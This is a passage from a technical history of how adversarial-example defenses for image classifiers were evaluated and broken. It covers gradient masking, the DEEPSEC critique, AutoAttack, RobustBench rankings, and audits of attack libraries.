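| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, strongest version | MNIST | Over 95% | 55% |

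Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which didn't use the encoding, kept 47% accuracy under attack at the same budget. The encoded network had trained against an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it never learned to resist a better one. There was a sign of this in the original results, where adversarial examples from another model lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

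Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The two defenses that held up were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them had a reported accuracy of only 16% at half the usual perturbation budget.

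### The competition's two best defenses under white-box attack

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested the ideas behind the two best defenses from the NIPS 2017 competition. They used ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 2/255, half the smallest in the contest.

The winning denoiser kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images computed on the undefended classifier, a test that Liao and colleagues had presented as white-box. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used unmodified PGD to reduce accuracy to 0% as well, at 4/255, and to make the defended network choose a randomly selected wrong class every time.

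The denoiser is an ordinary neural network that does not mask its gradients, so anyone could have put it inside a CleverHans Model object and run the same test. Liao and colleagues called their own attacks "oblivious", a term from an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner. Athalye and Carlini replied that the term had only described an extremely weak attacker, useful for showing that some defenses fail even against that attacker. A real attacker would at least consider that a defense might be present.

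The runner-up's random resizing and padding did hide the gradient. In Uesato and colleagues' replication, the defense kept 36% accuracy against Xie and colleagues' strongest attack, which used 21 fixed patterns, but only about 1% against an attack that drew a new random pattern at every step. Athalye and colleagues' result for the same defense, 0.0% at 8/255 in the table above, counts an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten. Both groups tested the random layers without the adversarially trained network used in the contest entry, so neither result is the entry's white-box accuracy.

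Uesato and colleagues credited the competition with real progress against attackers who cannot see the defense, but criticized white-box claims. They also introduced SPSA, the gradient-free attack that CleverHans added that June, and used it to check whether adversarial training masks gradients. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA. Only 0.2% of images fooled the network under SPSA but not under PGD. If the network had been masking its gradients, SPSA should have done better.

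### The DEEPSEC dispute

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built *DEEPSEC* to compare attacks and defenses on a single platform. They wrote their own versions of 16 attacks and 13 defenses and tested them against each other on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They published their results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, where Carlini presented a poster arguing that the results were badly wrong.

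Carlini's main objection in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019) is that the test the DEEPSEC paper called white-box is a pure transfer test. This can be checked in the project's own instructions, in which the user trains an ordinary network, computes adversarial examples on it and saves them, then trains the defended networks and runs the saved images on those.

Several attacks were also much weaker than they should have been:

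| Attack on MNIST | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% with Carlini's code on the same network |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% with CleverHans |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% in earlier work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% in earlier work |

The DEEPSEC platform's version of PGD adversarial training mixed in clean images, used too small a network, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These faults may be why DEEPSEC ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above it.

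Carlini raised equally serious objections to DEEPSEC's statistics. Over 16 runs, the success rate of DEEPSEC's FGSM had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, but the paper gave no error bars. It also averaged each defense's results over attacks in different norms, which measures performance against an attacker who randomly picks a norm and then an attack.

DEEPSEC tested defenses only on images that had fooled the undefended network, which reversed one comparison between attacks. A one-step attack aimed at the least likely class produced 134 such images, and 39% of them also fooled the network with PGD adversarial training. The iterative version produced 1,000, of which 16.3% did. The one-step attack therefore looks stronger in the table, even though only about 52 of its images fooled the defended network, compared with 163 from the iterative attack.

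Carlini examined only four of the attacks and one defense, and found a significant fault in each. He did not say how many of the other implementations were correct. CleverHans already had working versions of all five.

Ling and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. On their project page, they say only that they had "re-constructed" the code to make it easier to read and adapt. Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the *DEEPSEC* code as May 21, 2019, four days after the critique appeared online.

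### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had come out that February. Its nine authors included Papernot and Goodfellow of CleverHans, Rauber and Brendel of Foolbox, and Kurakin, who had organized the NIPS competition with Goodfellow. They also included Athalye, Carlini and Mądry. Much of the paper's advice goes against habits that the libraries and the contest had encouraged.

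| Habit | What had encouraged it | Advice in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with FGSM alone | CleverHans's model sentence | Never use FGSM as the only attack |
| Testing with the attack used in training | CleverHans's first tutorial | Add attacks that the network has not trained on |
| Keeping the default settings | All of the libraries | Tune the settings for each defense |
| Running everything on the list | Catalogs that list BIM and PGD separately | Use fewer, more varied attacks and adapt each one |
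| Attacking only the network inside the defense | Model wrappers and the contest's transfer attacks | Attack the whole defense |
| Reporting accuracy at a single ε | Fixed-budget attacks | Plot accuracy against ε until every attack succeeds |
| Averaging over attacks | The contest's scoring | Keep the best attack for each image |

Carlini and colleagues named CleverHans and Foolbox as useful aids to reproducible research and did not blame them for these habits. But the advice on varied attacks qualifies the 2017 recommendation from Foolbox's makers to run as many attacks as possible. BIM and PGD, for example, are so alike that when one fails, the other will probably fail too.

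Researchers can check whether an attack ran for enough steps by doubling the number. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first run was too short. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks generally stop improving before 100 or 1,000 steps, though in some cases they have needed a million. The first results for PGD used seven or twenty steps, which may be too few for a new defense.

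Other checks detect impossible results. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so if a defense still beats random guessing at that budget, the attack must be failing.

The first item on the checklist is a warning against following the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues warned that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest known defenses did not satisfy them all. They also estimated that only one paper re-tested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

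### Thirteen defenses with better tests

In 2017 almost no defense paper included an adaptive attack, one written for that particular defense. By 2018 a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still weakened or broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they chose from three leading conferences. The table shows six of these, all tested on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 for all of them except ensemble diversity.

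| Defense | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity, ε = 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

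Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, so their sample is weak evidence of how often defenses fail in general. They did report on every defense they had picked at the start.

Existing attacks were enough to break ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. The original evaluation used BIM, PGD and the momentum method, each with ten steps of size ε/10. BIM did better than PGD, which is odd because the two differ only in their starting point. A likely reason is that ten such steps can move a pixel by only ε in total, too little to cross the allowed range from a random point near one edge.

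Tramèr and colleagues started from the inventors' own code and changed the settings one at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

A different attack starts from a distant image that the network already misclassifies and uses gradients to move along the decision boundary towards the original image. The Boundary Attack is similar but does not use gradients.

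Another paper tested its detector with its own version of PGD, which left out the sign function. Cross-entropy gradients can be 100,000 times smaller when the network is confident than when it is unsure, so without the sign the attack barely changed images the network classified confidently. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit difference, whereas success rates with the two losses normally differ by a few percentage points at most. Tramèr and colleagues remarked that the detector's inventors had not used an attack from Foolbox or CleverHans. The inventors told them the omission of the sign was deliberate.

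The paper that introduced the error-correcting codes defense included a curve of accuracy against ε, and wrongly presented the curve's fall as proof that the defense did not mask gradients. The network still had almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where a ten-class network should get about 10%. A chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable, and removing that chain let the attack work.

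Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical", since known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defenses. No single attack would have worked on all of them, and they concluded that nobody can automate an adaptive attack.

### A defense that passes the checklist

Some authors had meanwhile started using the five signs of masked gradients as a test, and took a defense's robustness to be real if it showed none of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reported a case it missed.

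Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, which learns how much noise to use during adversarial training. Its inventors say it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at ε = 4/255, first in the usual way and then with gradients averaged over 25 draws of the noise. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack for one version of the defense.

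| Attack | No noise | Noise | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.7% | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seems to add about ten points against either attack. Because it weakens both equally, PGD still does better than FGSM and the first warning sign never appears. Averaging the gradients removes the gain, and the noisy network then does worse against PGD than the plain one. Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defense passes all five checks. They recommended adding averaged gradients to the test but did not expect that to catch everything.

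### Whether the libraries were to blame

The libraries made it easy to mistake a weak test for a complete one. Papernot and colleagues had assured CleverHans users that a high score meant a robust model. Athalye and colleagues observed that once iterative attacks became the usual benchmark, new defenses appeared that seemed to resist them. An author going down a library's list might well choose the three near-identical attacks used in the ensemble diversity paper.

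But some of the worst errors came from people who did not use the libraries' code. DEEPSEC's attacks and the PGD without a sign were both custom code, and library versions would have given lower, more accurate figures. The denoiser failed once someone ran ordinary PGD on the whole defense. Tramèr and colleagues used Foolbox to build their attack on k-winners-take-all. Weak testing is also older than the libraries, since Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in August 2016, a month before CleverHans came out.

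The ICLR 2018 defenses are a harder case. An author who ran every gradient attack in CleverHans on thermometer encoding, even with generous settings, would still have learned little, because BPDA was new and the library had no substitute for it until it added SPSA. The mistake was to treat the library's list of attacks as complete, which the promise in the CleverHans report encouraged.

More of the individual failures came from misuse of the tools than from the tools themselves, but neither explains why the thirteen defenses of 2020 failed. Nearly all of their inventors had gone beyond the standard attacks and written adaptive ones, yet still overestimated their defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle as ongoing. The inventors of a new defense usually test it themselves, and they hope the attacks will fail.

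## AutoAttack and RobustBench, 2020 to 2026

Many of the broken defenses had looked strong because their inventors tested them with an unsuitable attack, or a good one with poor settings. To remove these choices, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. The user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε.

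Croce and Hein found that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could test their defenses badly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works on new defenses without being tuned to each one. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any defense, not as the strongest possible one.

### Auto-PGD and its step size

The first two attacks are versions of PGD. When PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, and the result depends heavily on the step size the user chose. Doubling the number of steps, as the 2019 guide suggests, may not reveal this problem, because extra steps don't help once the run has stalled.

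Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one edge of the allowed L∞ range to the other.
2. At each iteration, move three quarters of the way to the point that PGD would choose, and add a quarter of the previous move.
3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
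4. After halving, continue from the point with the highest loss so far.

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. To keep its first step size, the attack must raise the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. The long first period lets it explore the whole allowed region, and in later periods it searches more closely around the best point. The 75% threshold and the checkpoints are also settings, but Croce and Hein fixed them for all models.

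### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a newer CIFAR-10 network, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's decisions.

They therefore designed a loss that such a constant cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three largest logits in descending order and y is the correct class, then

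$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales both differences equally, so the ratio stays the same. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. For logits of 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400 = −0.5. Cross-entropy has a usable gradient only for the smaller logits.

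The loss is positive only when the model makes an error. It needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to the earlier two-class example.

The targeted version needs a different denominator. If the target class were in third place, the numerator and denominator above would be equal and the loss would be stuck at −1, with no gradient. Croce and Hein replaced z₍₃₎ with the average of the third and fourth logits:

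$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

On 43 networks trained to resist L∞ changes, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best fixed-step PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%. Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss gave an average of 49.5%, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

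### FAB, Square Attack and the order of the four

The third attack is FAB, a minimum-norm attack that the same two researchers had published in 2019. Like DeepFool, it replaces the decision boundary with a linear approximation at each step. The original version considers the boundary with every other class, which takes too much memory when there are 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a version that targets one class at a time. FAB succeeds on an image if it finds a misclassified input within distance ε of that image.

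Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is useful against defenses that mask them. It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to an error.

| Order | Attack | Goal | Effort for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any error within ε | 100 iterations |
| 2 | Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Each of nine wrong classes, within ε | Nine runs of 100 iterations |
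| 3 | Targeted FAB | The smallest change towards each of nine wrong classes | Nine runs of 100 iterations |
| 4 | Square Attack | Any error within ε | Up to 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so all of them are targets, but ImageNet has 999. Each attack runs only on images for which the earlier attacks found no adversarial example. AutoAttack thus keeps the best result for each image, as Foolbox's developers had advised in 2017.

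### More than 50 models tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 49 models without random components, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, which was 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, so a few of the smaller gaps may be sampling error.

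The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on four networks.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| The network with vanishing gradients, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
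| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On its own, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss beat the published figure for 45 of the 49 models and was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the published figure for only 21 models and was 89 points behind the best single attack in the worst case. Square Attack beat the published figure for 17 models, but these included all nine MNIST networks.

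AutoAttack's result on one MNIST network can be checked against a proof, because the network was trained to make its robustness verifiable. The proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. No such check exists for most of the other networks.

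For models with random components, Croce and Hein left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. They averaged each gradient over 20 draws. All nine results were below the published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

### RobustBench and its admission rules

Seven months later, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) began ranking published defenses on a public leaderboard using AutoAttack. It set the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is a quarter of the largest one in the 2017 contest. The L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255. Separate rankings measure average accuracy on images with natural faults such as fog.

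Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model:

- Models whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round their inputs. These need attacks without gradients, which are weaker, or a substitute gradient that someone has to design for each defense.
- Models that make random choices. Averaging gradients is not always enough to attack them, and the same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
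- Models that solve an optimization problem for every image. Computing gradients through the whole process is difficult or very expensive.

These restrictions match the three causes of useless gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. AutoAttack is reliable on the leaderboard partly because the restrictions exclude the defenses most likely to mislead it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the ranking, and say they will drop a restriction once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes.

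Anyone submitting a model must also have a public paper and give the organizers the trained weights, though the weights need not be public. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model as unverified if they don't have its weights.

### How results from adaptive attacks enter

The four attacks can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets the rules. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack found many adversarial examples that the three gradient attacks had missed. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

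Because of this case, the organizers made AutoAttack warn the user when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. At the time of the paper, the k-winners-take-all network was the only entry with this warning.

Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard has one column for AutoAttack's result and another for the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, which determines the rank. In early 2026, the top two entries on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 under L∞ showed how much this can matter:

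| Entry | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. WideResNet-94-16 with adversarial training | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2. The same network with an added operator, MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |

When tested with AutoAttack alone, the network appeared 1.6 points more robust with the operator than without it. Auto-PGD with BPDA, the substitute-gradient method from 2018, showed that the modified network was at least 0.6 points below the original's measured figure, so the standard test would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

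### The leaderboard after six years

The model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the *RobustBench* package show steady but slowing progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first row below comes from the AutoAttack paper.

| Year | Best new model | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
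| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The best results in the other tables are 85.0% for CIFAR-10 under L2, 42.7% for CIFAR-100 and 59.7% for ImageNet. The newest models in these tables date from 2024. The code had not changed since March 2025 when Ecosyste.ms last checked it that August, so the lack of newer models may reflect slow maintenance as well as slow progress.

Much of the gain on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, came from larger networks and more data. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, put the largest training runs at 300 million different images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

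The RobustBench package tables include one undefended network for CIFAR-10, with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack, and one for ImageNet, but none for CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 benchmark of how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, is therefore not quite right to criticize the leaderboard for listing no undefended networks. But a single small network is a poor comparison for much larger defended ones.

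### One list for everybody

CleverHans and Foolbox had standardized the code for each attack but let the people testing a defense choose which attacks to run. RobustBench removed that choice, as the 2017 competition had, but it allowed attacks white-box access to the defenses, which the competition had not.

| | First libraries | NIPS 2017 competition | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacks | Usually the defense's inventor | Opposing teams | The organizers, plus outside attackers |
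| Who chooses ε | The user, or the attack's own search | The organizers | The organizers |
| Access to the model | Usually white-box | Transfer only | White-box, plus Square Attack |
| Score | The user's choice | Average over all attacks | Lowest known robust accuracy |

This removed a major source of error. The inventor of a defense can no longer rank high by running ten short steps of PGD or averaging a strong attack with weak ones. But the list is public, so inventors can still design defenses around it, as they could with CleverHans. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly for this reason.

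They also point out the same risk for attacks. Researchers had tested new attacks mainly on two well-known networks, and the top two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points. A collection of more than 80 downloadable models made broader tests practical.

The drawback was a narrower test, since a defense that works well at 12/255, or against changes to a few pixels, earns no credit for it. Croce and colleagues planned rankings for L0 and L1 changes, adversarial patches and combinations of norms, but none of these appear in the package tables. They also warn that a high score doesn't make a model safe to use in practice.

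*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on another omitted measure, how often small random changes cause errors. Adversarial training usually improved resistance to both random changes and attacks. Methods designed only for random changes kept higher accuracy on clean images but gave less protection against attacks.

### Still the usual test in 2026

Recent papers still use AutoAttack even when their models do not qualify for the leaderboard. Habibi and colleagues trained a network of artificial oscillators without adversarial examples. The oscillators start in a random state, so they tested the network with the random version of AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 draws. They reported 76.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

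That is above RobustBench's top figure of 73.7%, but they treat the leaderboard's figures only as context because the tests differ. They also ran longer PGD attacks, transfer attacks and Square Attack. Later attacks broke earlier random defenses, so an attack by someone outside the team would be more convincing than any of these tests.

AutoAttack has also become the standard for judging faster tests. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested a screening measure that takes about a thirtieth of the time. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, which means the two put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. This agreement does not show that the measure is right where AutoAttack is wrong, and Talluri cites a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses.

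### Rankings that change with ε

*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026 by Luca Scionis, Luca Melis and colleagues in Italy, is a more fundamental criticism of the leaderboard's method. The team ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten values of ε and ranked the models again at each value.

On CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five places. On ImageNet under L∞, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small ε the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on clean images. Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses had been trained against L2 changes, whereas RobustBench tests models in the norm they were trained for, so its own L2 ranking may be more stable.

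A ranking also depends on the strength of the attack. Scionis and colleagues therefore built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which measure the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. They counted each forward or backward pass through the model as one query and let the user choose a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

They built the ensembles as follows:

1. Run seven minimum-norm attacks on 17 models, with extra runs from random starts and towards particular wrong classes, and record the distances found after every 10 queries.
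2. Take the smallest distance for each image as the best known result.
3. Start with an empty ensemble. Add the run, or the extension of a run, that brings the ensemble closest to the best known results for each extra query, as measured by a score from AttackBench, a benchmark of attacks.
4. Repeat until the next addition would exceed the budget.

One of the seven attacks is a new version of Auto-PGD. It tightens its limit on the perturbation after each success and loosens it after each failure, so one run can find a minimum distance.

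The table gives results with 12,000 queries on 13 models that were not used to build the ensembles. The first two columns of results show the number of models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual ε | Average accuracy left, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
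| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The whole-curve comparison favors the new ensembles, because the best known results come from the same attacks that the ensembles use. AutoAttack also works at one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to draw its curve through ten points. Neither problem affects the comparison at the usual ε, where AutoAttack is still slightly stronger under L∞, the most common norm.

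AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on average, depending on the model and norm, and needed the fewest on the weakest models. Its advantage under L∞ therefore did not come from using more queries. Under L2, even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual ε.

The ensembles can also save time when someone compares a new defense with an established one. If the new defense's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the old one's after 12,000, the user can stop, since more queries can only lower the new curve further. The measured curves do not prove that the new defense is weaker, because the old defense's curve is also an upper bound.

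### A ranking without a chosen ε

To rank the defenses, Scionis and colleagues imagine an ideal model that is as robust on each image as the best of the tested models. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the ideal model's curve. Because the area under a curve equals the average minimum perturbation, this is the same as

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_g d_g(x_i)},$$

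where d_f(xᵢ) is the smallest change to image i that the ensemble finds for model f, and g runs over all the tested models.

The denominator is the same for every model, so the index ranks models by their average minimum perturbation. Rauber and colleagues chose the same measure for Foolbox in 2017, but the index computes it with much stronger attacks. Adding a very robust model to the pool lowers all existing scores by the same factor but leaves their order unchanged.

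Ranking models by DOI can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy at a fixed budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one model keeps 66.7% accuracy, while two others keep 67.9% and 67.8%. But the first model has the highest DOI under L∞, at 87.7% compared with 83.8% and 83.7% for the other two, because it stays more accurate at larger budgets.

The index gives equal weight to every part of the range of budgets, up to the largest distance found for any model, so it still depends on a judgment about which budgets matter. The user also has to choose a norm, and the model that ranks first under L∞ is only 16th of 20 under L2.

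The index also assumes that the ensemble comes close to the true minimum for every model. All seven attacks in the pool use gradients, and the researchers acknowledge that these attacks cannot fairly test defenses that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Each of AutoAttack's other attacks left the k-winners-take-all network with at least 32% accuracy, while Square Attack helped bring it down to 7.4%.

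## Audits of the libraries, 2022 to 2026

CleverHans was meant to supply reference implementations so that papers naming the same attack could be compared. Such comparisons work only if the code implements the named attack correctly. Largely the same researchers, at the universities of Cagliari and Genoa, ran two audits of attack libraries. The first found the same fault in the PGD attack of four popular libraries. The second found that the same attack could be strong in one library and weak in another.

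### PGD and the last point of the search

PGD tries to raise the loss at every step, so its last point is usually its best. But a long step or a misleading gradient can make the model classify the image correctly again after an earlier step had fooled it, so an attack should return the best point it has visited. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that PGD in CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Kim's *Torchattacks* (2020) returned the last point instead, even when an earlier one had succeeded. CleverHans and ART each had separate code for three frameworks, and every version had the fault.

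The three-input classifier with one rectified linear unit, used earlier to compare FGSM and BIM, is enough to show the effect. Its score is

$$\tilde{s}(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.55 + 3\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.45),$$

and a positive score means label A. The attack starts at (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) without a random step and takes five steps of 0.10 with ε = 0.15.

| Step | Point | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
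| Start | (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) | 0.350 | A |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.150 | A |
| 2 | (0.35, 0.40, 0.45) | −0.025 | B |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.50, 0.45) | 0.025 | A |
| 4 | (0.35, 0.40, 0.45) | −0.025 | B |
| 5 | (0.35, 0.50, 0.45) | 0.025 | A |

After two steps, x₁ and x₃ have reached their limits, but x₂ keeps jumping across 0.45, where its gradient changes sign. The attack succeeds at steps 2 and 4, but the library returns the point from step 5, so the test counts the input as robust.

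AutoAttack has a related fault. When it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This does no harm in a direct test, because the attack has failed on that image anyway. But in a transfer test, the second model receives the unmodified image instead of a perturbed one that might have fooled it.

The last-point fault can only make a model look more robust, by an amount that depends on the model. Pintor and colleagues did not observe it when they ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. They also tested k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer, which makes the loss surface very jagged. There, PGD had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23 of 100 images. The network's measured accuracy was 67%, but it would have been 44% if PGD had returned the best point.

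The adversarially trained network scored 48%. The fault therefore accounts for all of k-winners-take-all's apparent 19-point lead, although 100 images are too few to show which defense would score higher without the fault. Running the same library release on both defenses, as the CleverHans rules specified, would not have removed the fault.

### Six ways an attack can fail

The last-point fault is one of six failures that Pintor and colleagues describe. Four were already known. The other new one is an attack that gets stuck in a flat region, where it would fail even with no limit on the perturbation. They wrote an automatic check for each failure:

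| Failure | What the check looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A step in the model has no usable gradient | A gradient of zero, or an error in computing it | Substitute gradient (BPDA) |
| The gradient is random or noisy | A loss that varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over many draws |
| The code returns the wrong point | A failed last point after an earlier success | Return the best point |
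| The attack stops too early | A best loss that is still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defense | Success on the substitute model but not on the real one | Attack the whole defense |
| The attack gets stuck | Failure with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

The user first checks the gradients on a few images, because a full attack wastes time if the gradients are useless. The user runs the remaining checks after the attack. The last two remedies need someone who understands the defense, so the procedure is only partly automatic. As with the 2019 guidelines, passing every check does not prove that a model is robust.

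They repeated the original tests of seven defenses on 100 images each, applied the remedies, and ran Auto-PGD for comparison.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original test | Under Auto-PGD, better of two losses | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
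| Detector tested with PGD without the sign | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
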